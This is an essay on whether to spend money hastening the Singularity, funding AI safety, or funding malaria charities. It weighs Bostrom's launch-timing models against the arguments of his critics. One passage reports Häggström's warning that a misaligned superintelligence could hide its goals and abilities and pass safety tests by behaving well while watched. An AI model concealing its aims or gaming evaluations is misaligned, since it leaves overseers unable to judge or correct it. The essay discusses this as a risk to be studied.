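Fox thought that if people had invested too little so far, contributing would be the best choice even for a selfish person. This doesn't follow for a small donor, whose $1,000 will buy her only 0.03 cents of benefit even if the world is spending far too little for everyone's good. The claim is more plausible for someone who can make a large difference alone. Fox's example is Enrico Fermi and the other refugees who worked on the atomic bomb to keep Hitler from conquering the world. The Nazis were their personal enemies as well as humanity's, and few people could have replaced these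 scientists.

A very old billionaire might also have a selfish reason to give. At full responsiveness, giving $1 billion brings the Singularity forward by about twelve hours. If he has a 10% chance of dying each year, this raises his chance of living to see it by roughly one in 7,000. That is a terrible price, but he may have no better use for the money while he is alive.

Persuading other people, as the LessWrong post recommends, could move more money than the forty-year-old has. But each $1,000 is worth only 0.03 cents to her, so if she values her time at $25 an hour, an hour of persuasion would have to raise about $90 million to be worthwhile. The people she persuaded would also be tempted to let others pay, so she would probably need a government to tax everyone for the project.

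The free-rider problem doesn't deter an altruist, because she counts everyone's gain, not just her own. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that if every other Singularitarian died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone. By the formula, her money would have the most effect then, because hardly anyone else would be spending any. A donor's money would have much less effect in 2026, when others are already spending about $725 billion a year.

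## Speed against safety when a good outcome is not assured

A bad outcome could kill people who would otherwise have lived, but the calculations about hastening the Singularity counted it only as a wasted gift. On the forty-year-old's earlier figures, a Singularity that comes in time has a 10% chance of causing extinction. Hastening it would save people who would have died waiting, but it would also give researchers less time to reduce the risk of extinction.

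In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom tries to work out which of these effects matters more. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices, and it leads to very different advice.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks heart surgery is a better comparison for building superintelligence than Russian roulette, which some critics use. Refusing to play roulette is safe, but a patient with advanced heart disease who refuses a bypass may have only months to live. The operation could kill him or give him many more years in better health. Bostrom puts us all in the patient's position because ageing is fatal too.

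His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). With it, everyone can expect the 1,400 years mentioned earlier, which is 1 divided by a constant yearly risk of death of about 0.07%. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy when

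(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

A more general version allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now (1/40) and m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and let q₀ and q₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is then worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years and doesn't improve life, the limit is 33%. So the 97% depends almost entirely on the cure for ageing, and someone who expects AI to cure cancer but not old age should accept far less risk.

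The forty-year-old's doubt about whether she will share in the benefits makes little difference, because even a modest chance of 1,400 years outweighs her usual 40. If she has only a 70% chance of getting the 1,400 years and otherwise lives out the 40, the limit falls from 97% to 96%.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon. Bostrom allows for this in a second model, in which safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If the fraction is a tenth, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. In the meantime, people go on dying at the old rate. The delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

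t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is today's risk and r is the yearly fraction expressed as a continuous rate (about 0.105 for a tenth). If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once.

The formula implies launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). This threshold is about 19% if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and about 3% if it removes half. Above the threshold, another year of research removes more danger than people face by waiting.

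The table shows some of the delays Bostrom calculated, with and without a 3% discount rate. Under that rate, a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year further in the future it is.

| Share of risk removed each year | Risk now 20% | Risk now 20%, discounted | Risk now 50% | Risk now 50%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years |
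| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If research lowers the risk quickly, there is soon little left to remove, and if it doesn't lower the risk at all, waiting has no benefit. When the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 35.5 years. For a starting risk of 95% and the same rate, the paper's table gives 14.3 years, but this looks like a mistake, since the formula gives about 31.

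Discounting matters more than Bostrom's summary suggests. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the simple model from 97% to 44%, so if the risk is 50% and never falls, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching.

Bostrom also assumes that people value each extra year less the more years they have left. Few people would toss a coin that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. Drawing on research in health economics, he sets γ, the measure of risk aversion used earlier for savings, at 0.26. At this value, an extra year is worth only about 1.2 times as much to someone whose remaining life has halved. He also applies the 3% discount rate and assumes that life after launch is twice as good as life now. If the risk of extinction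 starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the risk is 21%.

### A check against the number of deaths

The forty-year-old also has about 40 years left, so the model should fit her case. With her 10% risk and no discounting, the formula gives no delay if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and a delay of about 1.6 years if it removes half each year.

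A simple calculation gives a different answer. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. A year's delay therefore saves lives among people now alive if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If her 10% chance of that outcome falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay cuts it by 1 point, the second by 0.9, the third by 0.81 and the fourth by 0.73. By this calculation, she should want to wait three years.

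The two answers differ because Bostrom's model assumes everybody faces a 2.5% risk of death each year. At that rate about 205 million people would die next year, more than three times the true number. He gets the 2.5% from a remaining life expectancy of 40 years by treating the risk of death as constant, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. The assumption matters little for delays of several decades. For the delays of a few years that he mostly recommends, it makes waiting look about three times as harmful as it is.

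This can change the advice a great deal. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months, while using the real death rate would justify waiting most of a decade. The gap is smaller if later life is twice as good and she discounts at 3%, because delay then has drawbacks that don't depend on the death rate. In that case, Bostrom's formula gives no delay, and using the real death rate gives about 2.4 years.

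The best date also varies from person to person. If a 50% risk falls by a tenth a year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with ten years to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 55 years to live should want to wait twelve years. He points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from haste, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should prefer an earlier date. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more to answer the possible objection that people of that age have already had a full life. Over two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

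### Fast to the harbour, slow to the berth

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope their methods carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress, then diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25% a year for one year, and much more slowly after that. Those 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. At the pre-AGI rate of 5% a year, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years.

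This is why he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20%. If nobody can change when AGI becomes available, the best pause is about nine months. If people could have it immediately, the best plan would be to do so and pause for 1.3 years. Full deployment would then come 3.7 years earlier than if they had neither hurried nor paused.

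The advice depends on the burst of progress, and Bostrom assumed the figures for it rather than measuring them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its goals and its abilities. He thinks present systems already show the beginnings of the awareness needed to do this. If so, studying the real system might help much less than Bostrom hopes, because the system could behave well during the tests.

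Bostrom models imperfect tests, including a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because people can launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause by two years. The model leaves out the possibility that a system has learned to pass the tests and so fails less often than its true risk implies.

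A pause can also go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. It may push the work towards less careful developers or countries, or become a permanent ban. Computers may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Bostrom sees the fewest dangers when a leading company uses part of its own lead to take extra precautions, but he thinks any lead is now only a few months. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

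He also doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI becomes possible, since that depends on technical difficulty and on investment that competition already drives. So the first half of his slogan is a weak reason to donate to efforts to speed up AGI, even for someone who accepts the rest of the paper.

### Disputes over the 97%

Bostrom notes that one could read x as the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everybody does. One critic used this reading to attack the model. Suppose someone offered to kill 97% of people for certain and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. In the simple model, this deal is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% risk of extinction and a 3% chance that everybody gets such a life. Most people would find the deal monstrous, yet it seems better than the gamble to anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors could have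 children.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. The simple version leaves out fairness and diminishing returns to extra years of life. He added that holding a lottery to kill people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match.

The reply is fair about the 97% figure, which is easy to quote out of context, but less convincing about the later models, because their best plans can also involve large risks. The same critic ran the timing model with a 50% risk falling by 5% a year and found that the best plan was to launch when the risk was still 32%. People who launch superintelligence also impose the risk on others, many of whom would refuse it.

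Häggström makes this last point in terms of consent. He guesses that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would think the question was crazy and wouldn't name a percentage. He grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's own comparison to surgery supports him, since a surgeon doesn't operate on a conscious patient who says no.

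Other critics thought Bostrom had assumed too readily that death is the worst that can happen. AI might also leave most people at the mercy of whoever controls it, or in permanent misery. If every failure led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the limit on acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to about 49%. That is an extreme assumption, and one reader objected that the powerful would have no economic reason to enslave anyone once machines did all the work better. Still, someone who thinks such outcomes even slightly likely should accept less risk than Bostrom's tables allow.

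### Long life without superintelligence

In Bostrom's main models, people keep dying at the usual rate forever if nobody builds superintelligence. Several readers pointed out that medicine might end ageing without superintelligence. One complained that Bostrom had worked through eight scenarios of safety progress but never estimated how likely such a medical advance was.

The simple model leaves out the chance that medicine will greatly extend lives without superintelligence. If there is a 30% chance that it will give people now alive 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 40, or 448 years, and the limit in the model falls from 97% to 68%. Kurzweil's prediction that people will reach longevity escape velocity by about 2032 would therefore be a reason for patience, if medicine can get there without superintelligence.

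Bostrom examined what happens if the death rate drops before launch. With AGI already available and a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. In another example, he suggests that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because people would be no more likely to die during that wait than they are over ten years now.

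In reply to his critics, he agreed that better longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay, but said progress had been slow so far. He hopes AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early. Some readers asked about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He thinks there is some chance it already works, but hardly anyone signs up. He accepts the criticism in principle but disagrees about how likely the alternatives are, and nobody in the exchange offered much evidence on that.

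### Whether only living people count

Bostrom's choice of a person-affecting view drew the most criticism. Häggström thought it out of character, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. He suspects that Bostrom could use the limitation to disown the paper's advice whenever anyone objects to it. He also thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for studying the person-affecting view first and leaving the other view to future work that might never appear.

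Bostrom answered that he treats the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethical position, or as one party in a "moral parliament", where each moral view gets votes according to how plausible it is. He had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective. He added that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live.

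Some defenders of the view think that never coming into existence harms nobody, because there is no one to be worse off. Others don't want the needs of eight billion people to count for almost nothing compared with guesses about the next million years. A few critics have called the view selfish or even sociopathic, which is unfair because it gives every living stranger's interests the same weight as one's own.

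A better objection is that living people care what happens after they die. They want their grandchildren to have children, and many would give something up for that. Bostrom's paper covers concern for living relatives, which he suggests roughly cancels out because old and young people worry about each other, but the wish for humanity to continue has no opposing concern to cancel it.

One reader tested how much this wish would matter by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. A small concern for the future can therefore double the delay, because life expectancy changes very little around the best date, and waiting longer greatly reduces the risk.

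### If future people count as well

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered the losses from delay from an impersonal perspective. The waste is the energy of stars that nobody is there to use, and every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. He showed that even a very long delay can still be worthwhile in theory if it lowers existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

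Suppose civilisation could last a billion years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that future and extinction would lose all of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. The stakes look larger still when measured by the possible number of future people, which *It's good to create happy people* puts at around 10⁵² or more. It cites an estimate by the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves that each dollar spent on reducing existential risk adds ten billion people to the expected future population. Figures like these rest on guesses about the very far future, but safety would still be preferable to speed if the future were a million times shorter.

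The impersonal view doesn't always favour delay, because superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others, and to raise it otherwise. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. Selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than that. Binder therefore worried that sharing safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because a reckless developer might use them as a reason to launch sooner.

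The table shows how much a year's delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile under each view. The last two rows use made-up figures for illustration.

| Who counts | What a year's delay costs | Cut needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, in Bostrom's model without discounting | 2.5% of them die | About 2.4 |
| People alive now, at the real death rate | 0.75% of them die | About 0.75 |
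| Everyone who might ever live, if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | A 0.1% chance of losing the future | About 0.1 |
| Everyone who might ever live, if there are no other dangers and the future lasts a billion years | A billionth of the future | 0.0000001 |

If the forty-year-old's 10% falls by a tenth in the coming year, that one-percentage-point cut is enough to justify the delay in every row except the first.

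Toby Ord argues that the value of advancing progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose humanity reaches a new stage of progress every year for 100 years, and a year at stage 1 is worth one unit, a year at stage 2 is worth two, and so on. Now suppose people skip stage 1. If an asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, they swap a year worth 1 unit for a final year worth 101, a net gain of 100. But if a technology discovered after stage 100 kills them, they reach it a year sooner and lose the year worth 1 unit without gaining another.

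Ord thinks the general case for speed is weak because nobody knows which kind of ending to expect, and that it matters more which kinds of progress come first. His argument is especially strong for superintelligence, which might itself cause the ending. It is weaker on a person-affecting view, because people alive now benefit if a good Singularity arrives before they die, however long humanity lasts afterwards.

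### The call for a slower pace in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects both rapid progress and great benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Häggström feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to move even faster.

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

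Amodei's call for a slower pace doesn't necessarily conflict with Bostrom's advice. Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, so he may think we are close to the late stage, when Bostrom wants a pause. A slower pace could also suit a company already near the front, so his call is limited evidence of danger. But a person can evidently share the forty-year-old's hopes for AI and still not want to hurry.

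Even if she counts only people alive today, there is a good case for spending her money on safety instead of speed. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million of those people on average, about as many as would die in 16 months. Bringing the Singularity forward by 16 months would cost about $960 billion, on the earlier and very generous assumption that the date responds fully to spending. Safety research is therefore the better use of her money if it can cut the risk by a percentage point for less than that. Nobody knows how much such a cut would cost, but if the date responds only a tenth as well to spending, the threshold rises to nearly $10 trillion.

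## Giving to people in need today

The forty-year-old could also leave AI alone and give her $1,000 to people who are ill or poor now. They need to survive until the Singularity arrives, so ordinary charity can still matter even if she is right and machines soon cure illness and end poverty. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, according to GiveWell (2026), a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. It calculates that seven in eight of these children would survive if they faced the death rates of rich countries. If the Singularity took twenty years to arrive and nothing else improved, more than 80 million young children in these countries would die first.

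### Aaronson's reasons for working on present problems

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson insisted that the prospect of superintelligent machines doesn't excuse anyone from dealing with war, poverty, disease and climate change. He shared Kurzweil's hopes, and would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that would rid the world of disease and death. But he gave several reasons for spending his own life on other things.

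His first reason was that people should tackle easier questions first, which is also why he doesn't spend his life on P versus NP, the most famous problem in his own field. His second was that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one. He couldn't say what might make copying brains into computers look foolish, but he doubted that any forecast of the twenty-first century written before 1950 would avoid seeming quaint now. His third reason was comparative advantage. Some clever people already devoted themselves to the Singularity, just as some should worry about asteroids, so everyone else had less need to work on it.

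If the Singularity is near, the second reason is much weaker, because Aaronson based it on the Singularity being far away. The first reason can still help donors choose which AI research to fund, but it doesn't justify ignoring AI. For example, before anyone can control a superintelligence, researchers might learn how to tell when an existing system is misleading its users.

As the Singularity approaches, the third reason becomes a stronger argument against donating to hasten it, because companies invest more of their own money. How the reason applies to safety research is less clear, because malaria has other donors too. Mitchell Porter, a commenter, objected that humanity can't wait until it has achieved universal well-being to deal with advanced technology, so people must divide the work. He was right about humanity as a whole, but an individual donor still has to work out which part of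 the work needs her $1,000.

Aaronson also mentioned the Doomsday argument. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the very first humans, which would be a striking coincidence. But if civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after they fill their planets, most people who ever live will live near the end, so our living then would be no coincidence. He had read the rebuttals and was left with a general wariness of optimism. If the forty-year-old shares that wariness, she should lower her 80% probability of a good outcome but doesn't need to change her 90% probability for the date.

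### Pascal's mugging

By 2010, several readers had asked GiveWell what it thought of the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, replied in *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't think the institute was a good place to donate.

A commenter, Paul Crowley, asked how even the best charity for living people could compete with one that slightly reduced existential risk. Karnofsky agreed that it couldn't if such a charity existed, but he hadn't heard of a project that he expected to do more for humanity's survival than everyday good works do by adding to the world's resources and skills. The project also couldn't be a case of Pascal's mugging.

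In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. You are almost certain he is lying. But if you multiply the lives by any probability you can honestly assign, handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. If it doesn't, he can promise more lives. Most people think paying him would be a mistake, but they disagree about why.

Karnofsky also disliked how little the arguments for existential risk charities depended on facts. He thought they would sound equally convincing whatever the world was like and whoever was asking for the money. In 1710, for example, someone could have argued just as convincingly that the smallest cut in the risk of extinction outweighs any number of present lives, though nobody could have named a project that would reduce the risk. Karnofsky preferred work that should produce visible results fairly soon,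 because the people doing it can find out if they are wrong.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead answered with the example of voting. In some American swing states, a voter has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election. Nobody calls voting a mugging, because the voter is one of many people whose votes together decide something important. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would reduce the expected risk by one in a billion. With nearly seven billion people alive in 2010, that came to about seven lives saved in expectation. Beckstead conceded that the comparison isn't perfect, since millions of other people vote and few were working to prevent extinction.

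Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't bother him, and that he would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He used "mugging" to mean a case in which he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. Beckstead thought people could often set a minimum probability even then. For example, he couldn't say how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he was sure the chance was at least one in a thousand. He added that ignoring a risk is also a choice, and might be a bad one.

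They ended up disagreeing more about the institute than about probability. Karnofsky couldn't set any minimum for its chance of success, and accepted that someone who put the chance above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion. Beckstead's method works well for the claim that AI might cause a catastrophe, since a person can defend a minimum of 1% with evidence, but less well for the claim that a particular charity will prevent one.

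### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute, which wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that would give a superintelligent machine goals in harmony with human ones. His first objection was that even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the theory, switching on the machine would still carry a more than 90% chance of disaster, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

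Second, he thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the plan itself. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because nearly all software did, and thought a tool might help people solve the safety problem. Third, he thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's idea of Friendliness would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet.

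Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and published little research, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered by the institute in writing. Some supporters argued that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky again called this Pascal's mugging, and pointed out that Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the institute rejected the argument too.

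Four years later, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, explained why he had gone from doubting work on AI risk to advocating it. He had once assumed that experts had good reasons for being unconcerned, perhaps related to the distinction between tools and agents. After getting to know AI researchers, he concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, because the problem didn't belong to any branch of computer science. He also read about the history of philanthropy and found many donors who had achieved a great deal through foresight and reasoning, without quick feedback. He still saw a strong case for preferring charities with good feedback, such as those GiveWell recommends.

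Of Karnofsky's 2012 objections, the second has held up worst, since companies now build agents that carry out long tasks on their own. By July 2025 he had joined Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the company's safety policy. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he put the odds of things going well at roughly even, though he thought humanity was handling AI about as badly as possible. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but he changed his mind long before he joined it. His example suggests that a donor who rejected Pascal's mugging in 2010 could reasonably fund AI safety a few years later, once she had better evidence about the risk and the people working on it.

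### What it costs to save a life

The malaria charity is much easier to assess. The first four rows of the table show averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell (2021) last updated these figures in November 2025. The last two rows repeat the earlier illustration of hastening the Singularity.

| Use of the money | Cost of one treatment | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 | $3,500 |
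| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination | $146 | $4,500 |
| Nets against malaria | $6 | $5,500 |
| Hastening, if the date responds fully to spending | | $12,000 |
| Hastening, if it responds a tenth as well | | $117,000 |

Saving a life with $6 bed nets costs $5,500. Most of the people who sleep under the nets would have survived without them, so about 900 households have to receive one to prevent one death.

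The next gift will probably save fewer lives per dollar than these averages suggest. In an example from GiveWell, a charity saves 200 people with its first $1 million, at $5,000 each, by handing out nets where malaria is worst. Its next $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves 250 people, at $8,000 each. GiveWell expects its grants to become less cost-effective over time, perhaps quickly if it has much more to give away. It directed $427 million in its 2025 financial year and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. But even at $8,000, saving a life with nets would cost less than averting a death by hastening the singularity, on the assumption most favorable to hastening.

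Her choice among the four charities matters less than it seems, because if she gives $50 to the vitamin A programme, GiveWell may be able to give that programme $50 less and spend the money on nets instead.

At $5,000 a life, her $1,000 would save about a fifth of a life if she gave it to the malaria charity. To match that among the 8.2 billion people now alive, a gift to AI safety would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 1 in 41 billion. Nobody can estimate such a small effect directly, but like Beckstead's voter, she can estimate what everyone's contributions achieve together and calculate her share. If $10 billion spent on safety research would cut the risk by one percentage point, her $1,000 would save about eight people on average, forty times as many as the malaria charity. The two gifts would save the same number of lives if that percentage point cost $410 billion. She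 therefore needs some reason to believe that safety research works, and Karnofsky was right to ask for one, but she doesn't need to trust a minute probability.

### Children who may live to see the Singularity

The belief can also make ordinary charity more valuable. Cleo Nardo argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that anyone who expects superintelligence fairly soon should prefer charities that save lives to charities that improve them. Suppose a donor with $5,000 can save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria or give five Kenyan families $1,000 each, about a year's salary. If she was undecided before she considered superintelligence, she should now choose the child, who may then have a much longer and better life. The families would probably live to see the Singularity even without the cash.

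Suppose the child has a 30% chance of living to gain Bostrom's 1,400 years, and will otherwise live another 60. The expected gain is

0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 60 = 462 years

or nearly eight times the ordinary 60. Allowing for a 9% chance that everyone dies in ten years lowers it only to about 457.

Nardo counts Helen Keller Intl, which provides the vitamin A, among the charities that improve lives. But by GiveWell's figures, it saves lives for less than the other three, so the argument supports giving to it as well.

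The 30% may be too high for a child in Zambia. A commenter in *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people*, a forum discussion about global health work, says a donor has to believe that AI will go well for people in poorer countries, not just that it will go well in general. The forty-year-old's 50% was for herself, a worker in a rich country. But even a 5% chance would give the child 127 expected years, more than twice the usual number.

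The eightfold gain depends much more on whether distant years count as much as near ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 today and the ordinary 60 are worth about 28, so the prospect of the Singularity makes saving the child only about 5% more valuable. Many philosophers think it is wrong to discount other people's lives just because they are in the future, and a donor who agrees can use the full 462 years.

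The same reply raises a deeper doubt about whether this particular child's presence would make much difference to total happiness, since creating another happy person will be easy if machines can one day copy minds. This is a serious objection on the impersonal view, but it has no force on a person-affecting view, because a copy of somebody else does nothing for the child.

Counting long lives after the Singularity raises the value of hastening and safety work by more than it raises the value of saving a child from malaria. Anyone saved by hastening would otherwise have died just before the Singularity, so they get the full 1,400 years if it goes well. If the chance of that is 30% and the date responds fully to spending, hastening costs a little under $30 per year of life added. If the date responds only a tenth as much, it costs nearly $300. Saving the child costs about $11 per year of life.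 A safety project that turns a catastrophe into a good Singularity for everyone also gives each person 1,400 years, about three times the child's 462. A percentage point of safety could therefore cost about $1.2 trillion, rather than $410 billion, and still match the malaria charity. Someone who cites the child's long life as a reason to fund nets *instead of* AI safety is leaving out the long lives that safety work could also make possible.

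### Giving now or later

*Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) argues for giving to global health now. If superintelligence goes horribly, the donor won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need much help by then.

Someone replied that the outcomes aren't so binary. If AI displaces almost all human labour, capital could matter more than before, which might be a reason to keep some. The forty-year-old sees a nearly 22% chance of a world that gets rich without sharing the wealth. If her $1,000 grew twentyfold in that world and the poor still needed it, that possibility alone would be worth over $4,000 to them on average. But the owners of AI would be so rich that a few of them could pay for every net and vaccine with a tiny fraction of their wealth, so her savings would help only if none of them did.

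Philip Trammell has made a broader case for waiting, which he calls patient philanthropy. Investors demand interest partly because they are impatient. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can collect that interest and give more later. In the earlier example, interest of 2.8% a year included 1% for impatience and 1.8% for growth. As the people she wants to help grow richer, each dollar does 1.8% less good a year, so waiting increases the good her gift does by about 1% a year. After a century, it would do 2.7 times as much good as it would today.

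The forty-year-old believes there is a 59% chance that money will become useless within twenty years. That is a risk of about 4.4% a year, which outweighs that 1% gain. Even at the 4.5% return she hopes for on her pension, her $1,000 would grow to about $2,400, and a 41% chance of being able to use it is worth slightly less than $1,000 today. If the cost of saving a life also rises by 2% a year, waiting would do a third less good than giving now.

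She may have more to learn by waiting to fund AI safety than by waiting to fund malaria nets, since GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* already rates the evidence for nets as exceptionally strong. In 2012 Karnofsky advised people who were set on reducing existential risk, but unconvinced by the institute, to put their money in a donor-advised fund, which holds charitable gifts until the donor recommends where to send them. She couldn't take the money back for household spending. A donor who followed his advice could have taken his later change of mind into account when choosing where to give in 2016. But the nearer she thinks the Singularity is, the sooner safety money has to reach researchers to make any difference.

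Timing also affects what kind of help to fund. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* models a donor choosing between fast and slow projects. In the first year, the best fast projects do five times as much good as slow ones, but over the long run they do only a quarter as much. If the median date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2030, the donor should spend more on fast projects. For example, someone who expects wages to vanish by 2045 has less reason to fund a school that would raise its pupils' wages from then on, but can still fund a bed net that protects a child this year.

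*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* applies the same idea to discount rates, trying 3% and 5% a year. At 5%, a benefit twenty years away counts for a little over a third of its full value. A reader replied that the discount for life-saving charities should probably reflect only the chance of extinction or a global catastrophe, since a good outcome might make the saved lives longer or better.

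Few people who work on global health seem to adjust their plans for AI. *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, written by an employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies malaria nets, says that timelines don't matter to the job from day to day. Large donors who take AI seriously also still give to the poor. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* announced another year's support, on top of more than $1 billion already committed. Coefficient Giving deliberately divides its money between different moral views, so its decision doesn't show a small donor which single charity is best, but it does show that a donor can believe in transformative AI and still fund malaria nets on a large scale.

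### Generosity or one's own fortune

Instead of giving or relaxing, some believers worry that the next few years are their last chance to get rich before AI fixes everyone's place for good and leaves them in a "permanent underclass". In January 2026, Scott Alexander made fun of this fear in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks it mostly troubles people in Silicon Valley who are already well off. He sees only a narrow range of outcomes, between annihilation and unlimited plenty, in which a few oligarchs own everything. Even then, he says, the people who worry about this would be fine, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and with whole galaxies to share out, the worst they could expect is a moon of their own.

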